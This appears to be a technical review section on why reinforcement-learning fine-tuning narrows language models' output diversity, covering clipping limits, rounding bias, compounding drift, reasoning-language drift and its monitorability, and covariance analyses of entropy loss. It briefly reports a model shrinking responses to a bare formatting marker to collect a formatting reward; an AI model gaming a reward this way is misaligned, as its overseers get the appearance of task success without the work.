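Extra updates on the same batch still reduce entropy when clipping is used. Petrenko and colleagues trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which models complete tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. Models trained with GRPO, which made two passes over each batch with a clip range of 0.2, lost nearly 90 per cent of their entropy. Models trained with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its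 group, had one update per batch and lost considerably less. A third method, LOOP, calculated advantages as RLOO did but reused each batch as GRPO did, and its entropy behaved very much like GRPO's. The additional loss therefore seems to come from reusing the batch rather than from how GRPO scales its advantages.

### A tighter limit for rare tokens

The clip limits the proportional change in a token's probability, so a common token can gain much more probability in absolute terms than a rare one. The table gives the probability at which a token with a positive advantage loses its gradient.

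| Probability under the sampling policy | Upper limit 1.2 | Upper limit 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | none |
| 0.90 | none | none |

A token at 0.90 would need a probability of 1.08 to reach the limit, so it can rise to certainty without losing its gradient. With the usual range, this is true of every token above 0.83. A rare token at 0.01 that opens a new line of reasoning loses its gradient after gaining 0.2 percentage points. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) had already identified this problem in the original PPO, where a limit on the ratio tends to keep weakening actions that the current policy does not prefer.

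*DAPO* raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and calls the change Clip-Higher. In its first experiments, with the usual symmetric range, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. With the higher upper limit, its training curves show higher entropy, and the samples were more varied. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 0.8 and warns that lowering it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero, collapsing the range of possible samples. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) tested Clip-Higher separately, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and found it was one of several methods that reduce entropy collapse to varying degrees.

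Clip-Higher's wider limit seems too small a change to correct the imbalance between rare and common tokens. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* that it lets a token with probability 0.01 rise by only another 0.0008, while it removes the cap on a token at 0.80. They also estimate each permitted change's contribution to the KL divergence as ½p(r − 1)², where p is the token's old probability. At a ratio of 1.2, this is 0.016 for the token at 0.80 and 0.0002 for the one at 0.01. If the clip is meant to keep the KL divergence small, it restricts the rarer token about 80 times more tightly. Clip-Higher nevertheless raised entropy in *DAPO*'s runs, perhaps because the updates it restores all belong to tokens whose probability can still rise.

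### How each limit affects entropy

Clipping at the lower limit increases entropy, while clipping at the upper limit decreases it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to language models giving nearly all the probability to one token at most positions. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the leading token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 per cent of positions before training and 92 per cent after 360 steps.

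A token that starts with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, so only rare tokens reach it at such positions. Stopping their rise keeps the distribution concentrated and lowers entropy compared with an unclipped update. The lower limit also acts mostly on rare tokens, because a small shift in probability changes their ratios a lot, but it stops their fall and so preserves entropy. Park and colleagues proved both effects for a simplified model in which every token in every context has its own adjustable parameter. The effects depend on one token being dominant. When the team trained a freshly initialised network, whose predictions were close to uniform, on random rewards, entropy stayed roughly constant.

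When rewards are assigned at random, regardless of the response, unclipped updates don't change entropy on average, so any steady trend must come from clipping. With both limits at the usual 20 per cent, entropy fell, so the upper limit had the stronger effect. Entropy fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, and adding a KL penalty did not change the result.

Real training differs from the simplified model because tokens share weights and the optimiser retains information from earlier updates. Park and colleagues therefore copied a 3-billion-parameter model and its optimiser after one ordinary update, then gave each copy the same second update with different clipping. Compared with no clipping, the upper limit alone lowered entropy by 0.0016 nats, and the lower limit alone raised it by 0.0005 nats. These are the effects of a single update and may not persist over a long run.

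When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit in training with real rewards, entropy still fell, but less. Clipping therefore adds to a decline that has other causes. Park and colleagues also compared three settings on four mathematics benchmarks, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They ran each setting three times and averaged the results over three checkpoints around step 200.

| Setting | Pass@32 | Average accuracy |
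|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Removing the upper limit let the model solve more problems within 32 attempts (pass@32) without lowering its average accuracy. The gain did not extend to MATH-500, where pass@32 fell from 88.3 to 85.7 per cent, with large differences between runs. The loss from removing the lower limit is in the direction *DAPO* warned of, but it is within the variation between runs. The same pattern appeared in 15 further combinations of limits on a smaller model, where entropy was closely associated with pass@32 but not with average accuracy.

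### Rounding errors that imitate a different clip

Rounding in the software that calculates the ratio can shift the clipping limits without anyone changing a setting. Common training libraries round a model's outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. The program then subtracts the rounded logarithm of the old probability from that of the new one and takes the exponential to get the ratio. For a token with a probability of 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values of the logarithm are about 0.03 apart. A true ratio of 1.19 can therefore come out as 1.17 or 1.21, and 1.21 triggers the clip.

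Petrenko and colleagues proved that these errors raise the calculated ratio on average. The rounding errors are symmetric, but the exponential function curves upwards, so a positive error raises the ratio more than a negative error of the same size lowers it. The average calculated ratio is approximately the true ratio multiplied by 1 + Var(δ)/2, where δ is the combined error. Tokens whose probability is rising therefore tend to reach the upper limit too early, and tokens whose probability is falling tend to reach the lower limit too late. In effect, the upper limit is tighter and the lower limit looser, the reverse of *DAPO*'s adjustment, and both shifts reduce entropy.

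For the token at 0.01, the formula gives an average bias of less than a hundredth of one per cent, although a single error can reach 3 per cent. The proof establishes the direction of the bias, but the evidence for a practical effect comes from the experiments. Petrenko and colleagues counted clipped tokens in *DAPO* training and found that rounding increased the number clipped at the upper limit and reduced the number clipped at the lower one. Rounding changed whether a token was clipped for fewer than 0.1 per cent of all tokens.

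They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on AppWorld with unrounded outputs and with FP16, another 16-bit format that has more significant digits. With both changes, *DAPO*'s entropy, averaged over three runs, rose rapidly instead of collapsing. FP16 also reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training software, so the reversal can't be attributed to the clip alone. RLOO provides stronger evidence of the clip's role, because it uses no clip when it makes one update per batch, and rounding its outputs had no measurable effect. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of entropy collapse may have been artefacts of numerical precision. The same *DAPO* settings can therefore lead to opposite entropy trends on different software, which makes published entropy curves hard to compare.

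### Ten variants without a reference penalty

The gap in the last row of the first table can end a run that has no KL penalty to the starting model. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on 15,616 mathematics problems. They compared ten variants of the training method, all without a KL penalty, running each for ten passes over the data. The variants differ in whether the probability ratio multiplies each token's gradient, as in PPO, and in what restrains the ratio.

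| Variant | Ratio multiplies the gradient | Restraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | clip | collapsed |
| REINFORCE++ | yes | clip | collapsed |
| RLOO | yes | clip | collapsed |
| GRPO without clip | yes | none | collapsed |
| GRPO with dual clip | yes | clip, and a cap of 3 on the ratio when the advantage is negative | stable |
| GRPO with drift term | yes | clip and drift term | stable |
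| PG | no | none | trivial responses |
| PGD | no | drift term | trivial responses |
| CPG | no | clip | stable |
| CPGD | no | clip and drift term | stable |

The first four variants collapsed midway through training, after their ratios became highly unstable. (The RLOO in this comparison used PPO's clipped ratios, unlike the version Petrenko and colleagues trained.) Liu and colleagues attribute the collapses to tokens with a negative advantage and a very large ratio. The ordinary clip does not remove these tokens' gradients, which grow with the ratio, so a few bad samples can dominate an update.

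Dual clipping removes the gradient of a token with a negative advantage once its ratio exceeds 3. This stabilised GRPO, but it also stops the model from learning from the samples with the most extreme ratios. The drift term, which also stabilised GRPO, penalises the policy's KL divergence from the sampling policy. It gives a token that has left the clipping range a gradient that pulls it back, whereas the ordinary clip would give it none.

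PG, the plain policy gradient, doesn't multiply by the ratio, and its training curves stayed stable without any restraint. But its responses shrank until some contained little more than the marker that opens the reasoning, which was enough to earn the formatting reward. PG still scored 65.9 per cent on test problems from the same collection as the training data, against 65.3 for CPGD. On a separate set of olympiad problems, it scored 8.0 per cent, compared with 20.2 for the untrained model and 21.4 for CPGD. Adding the drift term to PG did not prevent this failure, but adding the clip did, even though only about 1 per cent of ratios reached the limits.

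The comparison covers one model and one set of problems, and it measures training collapse, not the loss of alternative solutions. In a run half as long, with the same settings otherwise, GRPO finished 6 per cent above the untrained model across six benchmarks, so a short test could have missed the instability. Liu and colleagues say that stopping early or lowering the learning rate reduces the risk without removing its cause. Like the clip, their drift term does not penalise the model for how far it has moved since training began.

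## How small permitted changes add up

Even a perfect clip would limit only each training step, not the whole run. For example, such a clip might keep every token's probability ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 at every step, including the tokens that the sampling policy did not choose. Real clipping falls short of this because it acts only on the sampled tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampled token's ratio as a noisy, single-sample estimate of how far the policy has moved. The ideal case still shows the most that the rule could guarantee.

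### Compounding the limit

The ratios reset to 1 at each training step, so the permitted changes multiply across steps. A token that loses 20 per cent of its probability at every step falls from 0.50 to below 0.001 in 28 steps (0.5 × 0.8^28 = 0.00097). A token can rise from 0.001 to 0.50 in 35 steps if it gains 20 per cent each time, or in 26 steps if it gains 28 per cent, the upper limit in *DAPO*. These are all far fewer than the 500 steps in InstructGPT's short run.

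The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If no probability changes by more than 20 per cent of its value in a step, the differences add up to at most 0.2, so the distribution moves a distance of at most 0.1. Over N steps it moves at most 0.1N. After ten steps this bound reaches 1, the largest distance possible, so it no longer limits the change. The bound is loose, because ten such steps can move the distribution by at most 0.64, but 30 steps can move it by 0.95.

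These figures are for a single choice of token, but the changes also multiply across a response. If each token in a 1,000-token response loses 20 per cent of its probability in one training step, the whole response becomes about 10^97 times less likely.

Entropy has a similar guarantee. The theorem of Petrenko and colleagues, which assumes exactly this ideal case, includes a lower bound on the new policy's entropy at each position:

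H(new) ≥ (1 − ε)H(old).

They derive it from the fact that KL divergence is never negative. It also follows from the concavity of entropy, which means that a mixture of two distributions has at least the weighted average of their entropies. If every ratio is at least 1 − ε, the new policy keeps at least a share 1 − ε of each token's old probability. The remaining probability adds up to ε, and dividing it by ε gives a proper distribution q. The new policy is therefore a mixture:

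new = (1 − ε) × old + ε × q.

By concavity, H(new) ≥ (1 − ε)H(old) + εH(q). Entropy is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves the bound.

With ε = 0.2, at least 0.8^N of the initial entropy remains after N steps, which is about 11 per cent after ten steps. The table compares this lower bound with an example in which two tokens start equally likely and one loses 20 per cent of its probability at every step.

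| Training steps | Probability of the falling token | Entropy left in the example | Guaranteed minimum entropy | Bound on total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 97% | 80% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 64% | 33% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 30% | 11% | 1.0 |
| 28 | 0.001 | 1% | 0.2% | none |

Real runs may come nowhere near the changes that clipping permits. To follow the path in the table, training would have to push the same token's probability down by the full amount 28 times in a row. In Liu and colleagues' stable run, only a tiny share of ratios reached the limits, which suggests that most changes are much smaller.

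### Steady movement and random walks

How far a run shifts a token's probability depends largely on whether successive changes go in the same direction. Suppose that each step changes the logarithm of the probability by 0.01, or about 1 per cent. If every change is downwards, the total after 1,000 steps is 10, and the token becomes 22,000 times less likely. If the direction is random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps it is 0.32, which changes the probability by a factor of about 1.4. A fall from 0.50 to 0.001 takes 622 steps if every change is downwards, but random changes would typically need nearly 390,000 steps to move the probability that far.

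There is some evidence that the movement is steady. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a straight line to the path of each weight across checkpoints from the training of DeepScaleR. The line explained more than 70 per cent of the variation for over 70 per cent of the weights, with most values near 80 per cent. For supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the values centred on 40 per cent, which is close to the average for a line fitted to a random walk. The model's outputs also changed almost linearly, and the pattern held across 13 combinations of model, data and algorithm.

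In work on human preferences, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported that the KL divergence between the initial and optimised policies rose monotonically during training. This would fit either steady drift in one direction or a random walk, which also tends to move away from its starting point.

### Steps on which the clip is inactive

Kim, Lan and Montreuil (2026), in *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games*, prove that clipping sets no limit independent of run length on the movement that accumulates over steps where the clip is inactive. They work on planning linked networks, such as hydrogen filling stations and the plants that supply them, and not on language models, but the proposition concerns the PPO update itself. When no ratio is at its limit, the update is an ordinary policy gradient. Noise in the advantages then moves the policy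 by an expected KL divergence of at least

½α²σ²λ

per step, ignoring smaller terms. Here α is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the noise. The last factor, λ, measures how strongly the policy responds to a change in its weights, in the direction where it responds least. Over K inactive steps, the sum grows in proportion to K.

The clip range, the learning rate and the number of updates per batch all affect which steps are inactive, so Kim and colleagues do not claim from this result that PPO's drift diverges in practice, or that no version of PPO could have a bound.

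The sum also differs from the distance to the starting model because it counts movements that later cancel. A policy that moved back and forth between two points would have a growing sum but no cumulative drift. For small steps, the KL divergence between the start and end of a random walk is roughly equal to the sum, while N equal steps in one direction produce a divergence about N times the sum. Proportional growth also requires λ to stay above some positive value, but large networks usually have combinations of weights that hardly affect the output, which would put λ close to zero.

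Kim and colleagues prove that, under an idealised alternative to PPO, the summed KL divergence between successive policies has a limit independent of run length. The alternative penalises each step for its divergence from the previous policy and increases the penalty as training continues, so the steps shrink quickly. A learning rate that shrank fast enough would have a similar effect on PPO. In their experiments, PPO's summed divergence over 1,000 iterations ranged from 0.003 to 2.21 across ten random seeds. Although PPO has no guaranteed limit, seven of the ten runs stayed below 0.60, the ceiling they calculated for the alternative.

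### Drift away from human language

A reward for the final answer leaves the wording of the reasoning free to change. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as KL(human‖model), averaged over prompts, where "human" is an idealised distribution of text people would write. The two distributions are in the opposite order from the usual KL penalty, so drift is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any text that a person might write.

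Drift has no upper limit under reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, according to a proof that treats a training run as any series of models whose expected reward never falls. For each prompt, the proof pairs the reasoning that people would be least likely to write with the best answer. It then mixes the starting model with a policy that always gives this response, and steadily increases that policy's share. The reward never falls, but the probability of all other reasoning approaches zero and drift grows without limit.

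Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has a finite limit in supervised fine-tuning. The training data includes the reasoning as well as the answer, so a model that moved too far from the data's wording would do worse on the training objective. The limit depends on the dataset and can be high, and they accept that a supervised run may drift farther than a reinforcement-learning run on the same task.

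The proofs do not model individual updates, and their series of models may go from the starting model to the final one in a single step. Ideal clipping would slow language drift but would not limit the total. If no token could lose more than 20 per cent of its probability per step, drift could rise by at most −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats, per token at each step.

The policy in the proof drifts by collapsing onto one response per prompt, but a model can also have infinite language drift while keeping nearly all its variety. An example is a model that never uses one common phrase but otherwise writes exactly as people do.

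### Does limiting drift cost reward?

Sullivan and Koller also prove that raising any limit on language drift far enough raises the maximum reward. The best possible policy never gives a wrong answer. People give every wrong answer with some small probability, so the best policy is infinitely far from human language. Any policy with finite drift can earn more by mixing in a little of the best one. They conclude that developers cannot make a model's reasoning easier to monitor without harming its performance at the frontier.

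The theorem's measure of drift also counts the removal of errors, so the theorem does not support a conclusion that strong. Suppose people answer a question correctly half the time, and a model keeps their wording for each answer but is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Its language drift is 2.8 nats. The drift rises to 3.9 nats at 99.99 per cent accuracy and is infinite at 100 per cent, although a reader could follow all three models equally well.

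Reversing the order of the arguments makes the KL divergence finite. If a fraction ρ of human responses are correct, a policy that reproduces only those responses has a divergence of −log ρ from the human distribution. Even if only one human response in 1,000 is correct, the divergence is 6.9 nats for the whole response.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model keeps the human reasoning on a problem people usually get wrong, but gives the right answer, it must have changed what the words mean. But the model could instead write a correct solution that people can read, even if they rarely find it themselves. Sullivan and Koller do not test the theorem experimentally. They cite DeepSeek's finding that a penalty for mixing languages made reasoning more readable but lowered performance, and note that bilingual people mix languages too.

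### Experiments on new tasks

Sullivan and Koller expected drift mainly when a model has to learn something new, not when it only has to bring out an ability it already has. They trained three small base models on GSM8K's school word problems, using either DAPO or supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, with five seeds for each. The DAPO runs used one update per batch, so clipping would rarely have taken effect.

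To measure how readable the reasoning was, the researchers cut each solution off at ten points and had three other models guess the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted as successful if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. They then repeated the test, replacing those three models with other runs of the same model and training method. In the table, a negative score means that reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised training.

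| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Readability to other models | Readability to runs of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma, 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The untrained models kept inventing further questions after answering, so their accuracy before training counts a response as correct if either its first or last answer is correct. By that measure, Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain in reward came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their reasoning became harder to follow. The results were similar when the researchers compared checkpoints with matching accuracy.

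In one Llama run, the model called a $100 grooming fee the cost of the dog but still calculated the correct discounted price. The models used this oddly worded reasoning to reach their answers. Replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another question sharply lowered the probability of its original answer.

The results fit the hypothesis, but three models and one dataset are not enough to isolate the effect of the task's novelty. Qwen also differs from Llama and Gemma in size and previous training. The scores compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, not with the starting model, so part of the gap could come from supervised training making the text clearer. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by reinforcement learning with different seeds had more trouble following each other's reasoning than supervised models did, which suggests that each run drifted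 in its own direction. The experiment did not measure how varied the responses were within a run. Drift often does lower diversity, but for separate reasons.

### Unintended brakes

Gemma drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy, since a model that rarely succeeds gets too little training signal to drift far.

A low learning rate also slows drift. Adam, a common optimiser, typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update. At a rate of one millionth, 10,000 updates in the same direction move a weight by about 0.01. Gradually lowering the rate to zero over the run roughly halves that distance, but doubling the length of the run doubles it.

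Reinforcement learning may also favour solutions close to the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that when many policies solve a new task, training on the model's own samples tends towards those with a small KL divergence from the base model, although it can still move further away. Sullivan and Koller use this tendency to explain why Qwen, which could already do the task, hardly drifted.

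Many developers save memory by training only a low-rank adapter, which can also restrict movement. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million.

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derive an upper bound on how far such an adapter can move a policy. For a single layer with a d-by-k weight matrix, the KL divergence from the starting policy is, with high probability and ignoring smaller terms, at most Xe^X, where

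X = C(2√r + √d + √k)² and C = η√k·Gt(1 + η√k·G)^t.

Here η is the learning rate, t is the number of updates and G limits the size of the gradient. The bound rises with both rank and the number of updates. For the 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, raising the rank from 16 to 128 increases X by 32 per cent, while doubling the number of updates more than doubles it. The formula therefore sets no fixed limit on a long run. Rottman and colleagues present it as a heuristic, because it assumes a binary classification task and plain gradient descent, and it stops being useful once the policy has moved far.

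Their experiments support the link between adapter rank and KL divergence over short runs. They trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters for 300 steps on GSM8K, with one seed. Ranks of 64 and above produced about ten times the KL divergence of ranks up to 16, with little difference in accuracy. In a separate comparison, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model stayed about ten times closer to the starting model when trained with a rank-16 adapter than when all its weights were trained. Without a KL penalty, the reward fell to zero when all the weights were trainable but stayed just below 4 with the adapter. The same learning rate can produce changes of different sizes in an adapter and in the full weights, so rank may not explain the whole difference.

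Staying closer to the starting model does not necessarily preserve variety. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, the GRPO runs that lost most of their entropy also used rank-16 adapters, with a learning rate ten times as high.

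## Why the drift narrows the distribution

A policy can drift without losing variety, for example by swapping the probabilities of two good answers, so drift alone cannot explain why entropy usually falls. The fall tends to come early. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sharp early drop across many runs that did nothing to preserve entropy. The experiments trained eleven open models without a KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gains.

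Three mechanisms could steadily lower entropy. Rewards may favour tokens that are already likely, likely answers may receive larger updates than equally good but less likely ones, and random sampling errors may accumulate. The first can be ordinary convergence, but the other two can shift probability from one correct answer to another that is no better.

### When likely tokens earn high rewards

At each position in a response, the network gives every token i a score zᵢ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ). If an update changes the logits by small amounts Δzᵢ, each probability changes, to first order, by

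Δpᵢ = pᵢ(Δzᵢ − m),

where m is the average logit change, weighted by probability. A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average. The changes in probability add up to zero, so the change in entropy simplifies to

ΔH ≈ −Σ Δpᵢ log pᵢ = −Cov(log p, Δz).

The covariance is positive when likely tokens also get the larger logit increases. Entropy then falls.

Let aᵢ be token i's advantage, the expected reward after choosing it minus the average over all tokens, and let η be the learning rate. The plain policy gradient changes the token's logit by an expected ηpᵢaᵢ. The factor pᵢ appears because the model samples likely tokens more often and so updates them more. Substituting this change for Δz gives ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, pa). The natural policy gradient, which measures step size by how much the distribution changes, removes the factor p and gives ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log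 p, a).

Take three tokens A, B and C with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, only one of which leads to a correct answer.

| Correct token | Advantages of A, B and C | Cov(log p, pa) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.062 | falls |
| B | −0.3, 0.7, −0.3 | −0.029 | rises |
| C | −0.2, −0.2, 0.8 | −0.032 | rises |

When B or C is correct, the rise in entropy is temporary. Training keeps raising the correct token's probability, and once that token dominates, each further increase lowers entropy.

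Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that raising a single token's logit lowers the entropy H only if the token's probability is above e^(−H). In the example this threshold is 0.36, and only A is above it. They also prove that, to first order, sampling from the current policy does not by itself tend to raise or lower entropy. If advantages were unrelated to probabilities, the effects of rewarding likely and unlikely tokens would cancel on average.

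Petrenko and colleagues derive a version of the formula for networks with shared weights, with a factor for how much an update to one token also moves another. They then drop this factor by assuming the gradients of different tokens' log-probabilities are at right angles. This cannot be exactly true, because the gradients, weighted by probability, sum to zero, so the simplified formula is only a guide to the direction of change.

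The covariance is usually positive because a pretrained model already tends to prefer correct answers. Petrenko and colleagues use this to explain why even RLOO, with one update per batch and no clipping, can lose entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the premise. Before training, the paper's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. After GRPO, both kinds were more probable and the gap between them was narrower, so the model's confidence was a weaker indicator of whether it was right.

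### Two tests that seem to disagree

Cui and colleagues reported that the covariance matched the entropy changes in their runs and stayed mostly positive throughout training. Two later tests produced very different results.

| | Jin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of log-probability with | the advantage, with and without the factor p | the logit change that actually occurred |
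| Interval | one training step | the stretch between two checkpoints |
| Data | five training settings, one 7-billion-parameter model | 44 intervals from 11 runs, models of 3 and 7 billion parameters |
| Result | rank correlations generally small | correlation of 0.968, direction correct in 42 of 44 cases |

Jin and colleagues suggest that the optimiser explains their weak correlations. The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but the team trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to its recent gradients. They did not test this hypothesis by changing the optimiser.

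In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the predicted and observed changes also agreed in size, with a slope of 0.993 and a median error of 12.7 per cent. This confirms the first equation, −Cov(log p, Δz), and suggests that the changes between checkpoints were small enough for a first-order formula. It does not show that advantages determine how the logits move, because the measured logit changes already included the effects of Adam, clipping and shared weights. The result is therefore compatible with Jin and colleagues' test, in which that step performed badly. Adam may be the reason the step fails, but shared weights could also be responsible, and so could noise, since entropy changes very little in one step. Yu and colleagues' runs were also fairly gentle, since they trained only low-rank adapters.

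Jin and colleagues provide stronger evidence by removing some tokens from the update. Their model started with an entropy of about 0.37, and all the runs below made four updates per batch.

| Tokens that contributed to the update | Final entropy |
|---|---|
| All tokens (GRPO) | 0.018 |
| Only tokens with zero or positive advantage | 0.015 |
| Only tokens with zero or negative advantage | 0.884 |
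| All except a few with high covariance (Clip-Cov) | 0.209 |
| All except as many random tokens with positive advantage | 0.058 |

Removing high-covariance tokens preserved much more entropy than removing the same proportion of tokens chosen at random from those with positive advantages. Covariance therefore identifies tokens that contribute to entropy loss, even though total covariance poorly predicts the change in entropy at a single step.

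The table also supports Jin and colleagues' argument that rewarded tokens cause most of the fall in entropy. In a real response, every token shares the advantage of the final answer, and the model was nearly certain of most of them. Penalising a failed response therefore mostly lowers the probability of likely tokens, which raises entropy. In the example where A is correct, by contrast, penalising B and C contributes half of the fall.

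A few tokens can account for most of the positive covariance in failed responses. Yu and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of tokens contributed 70 to 93 per cent of it in failed responses, but only 5 to 13 per cent in successful ones. These ranges exclude one run that broke down and GTPO, for which ties made the top group far larger than 1 per cent. They measure how concentrated the covariance is within each kind of response, not how much each kind contributes to the total.

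Cui and colleagues fitted performance R to entropy H with the equation R = −ae^H + b, where a and b are constants for each model, and concluded that models gain performance by losing entropy. Under this equation, performance reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero. Jin and colleagues found a counter-example when they added an adjustable entropy bonus that kept entropy near its starting value. Their model ended with an entropy of 0.31 and averaged 45.4 per cent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.0 per cent for ordinary GRPO at an entropy of 0.018. Entropy often falls as models learn, but this model reached similar accuracy without a large fall.

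The covariance formula describes total entropy, so it covers the removal of wrong answers as well as the loss of good ones. Under the natural policy gradient, two equally good tokens receive the same logit increase, so their relative probabilities don't change. The plain policy gradient multiplies each increase by the token's probability p, so the more probable token gets a larger one.

### How a small lead grows

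Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study that factor in a model that chooses between whole answers, each with its own logit. The expected reward is J = Σ pᵢrᵢ, and the advantage of answer i is aᵢ = rᵢ − J. Differentiating J with respect to zᵢ gives pᵢaᵢ, so in continuous training each logit grows at that rate. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, and therefore

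d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

If both answers have the same positive advantage a, the right-hand side is (pᵢ − pⱼ)a. The answer that is already more likely increases its lead even though it is no better, and the difference between the two updates grows with that lead.

Sinha and colleagues' equation supports a much weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse onto one answer is inevitable, even with equal rewards. They say this holds regardless of exploration, entropy bonuses and KL penalties.

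If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the logits don't change, however unequal the probabilities are. Sinha and colleagues argue that the more likely answer still gets a larger update because its probability multiplies the advantage, but that product is zero for every answer. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties add their own terms to the logit changes, so the equation no longer holds in the same form. With an entropy bonus, for instance, the best possible policy gives equally rewarded answers equal probabilities.

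Exponential growth also requires the gap between the two updates to persist, but the gap shrinks as the model improves. Suppose A and B are correct, C is wrong, and C has probability w. The average reward is then 1 − w, so both correct answers have an advantage of w, and the logarithm of p(A)/p(B) grows at the rate w(p(A) − p(B)). As the model learns to avoid C, this rate approaches zero.

Late in training, when A has nearly all the probability, w shrinks at a rate of about 2w², so w is roughly 1/(2t) after time t. The logarithm of the ratio then grows at a rate of about 1/(2t). Integrating this over time gives ½ log t, so the ratio grows as the square root of t.

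The share of correct answers that are A, q, can also be calculated from accuracy, ρ, because (2q − 1)³/[q(1 − q)]² is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ). In the table, A starts at 0.24, B at 0.16 and C at 0.60, and time is in arbitrary units.

| Accuracy | A's share of correct answers | Ratio of A to B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 71% | 2.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 85% | 5.6 | 66 |
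| 99.9% | 94% | 15 | 560 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 47 | 5,200 |

Sinha and colleagues are right that the leader keeps gaining and that the ratio has no upper limit. But tripling the ratio in the last row takes about eight times as long as all the training before it. The model also learns nearly all it can while B is still common. At 90 per cent accuracy, B accounts for more than a quarter of the correct answers.

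Standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. For a single prompt, this speeds up the learning and the loss of B by the same factor. A's share at each level of accuracy is therefore the same as in the table, but the ratio eventually grows in proportion to t rather than the square root of t.

### An update that keeps the alternatives

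Expected reward is the same whichever correct answer a policy gives. If A and B are both correct, a policy that always gives A earns 1, and so does one that splits its responses evenly between A and B. How much of B's probability remains therefore depends on how training reaches a high reward, and some training paths preserve all of it.

Exact mirror descent, an idealised form of the natural policy gradient, multiplies each probability by exp(ηrᵢ) and then rescales them to add up to 1. A and B have the same reward, so they get the same multiplier and the ratio of their probabilities never changes. In the example, A would still make up 60 per cent of the correct answers at 99.99 per cent accuracy.

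Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for an ideal update that maximises expected reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence of the current policy from the new one. An answer with reward r and old probability p gets a new probability of βp/(λ − r), where β is the strength of the penalty and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change.

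| Rewards | Exact policy gradient | Exact mirror descent |
|---|---|---|
| All answers equal | no change | no change |
| Two correct answers, one wrong | ratio between the correct answers grows as √t | ratio between the correct answers stays fixed |
| Two answers with unequal rewards | ratio grows in proportion to t | ratio grows exponentially |

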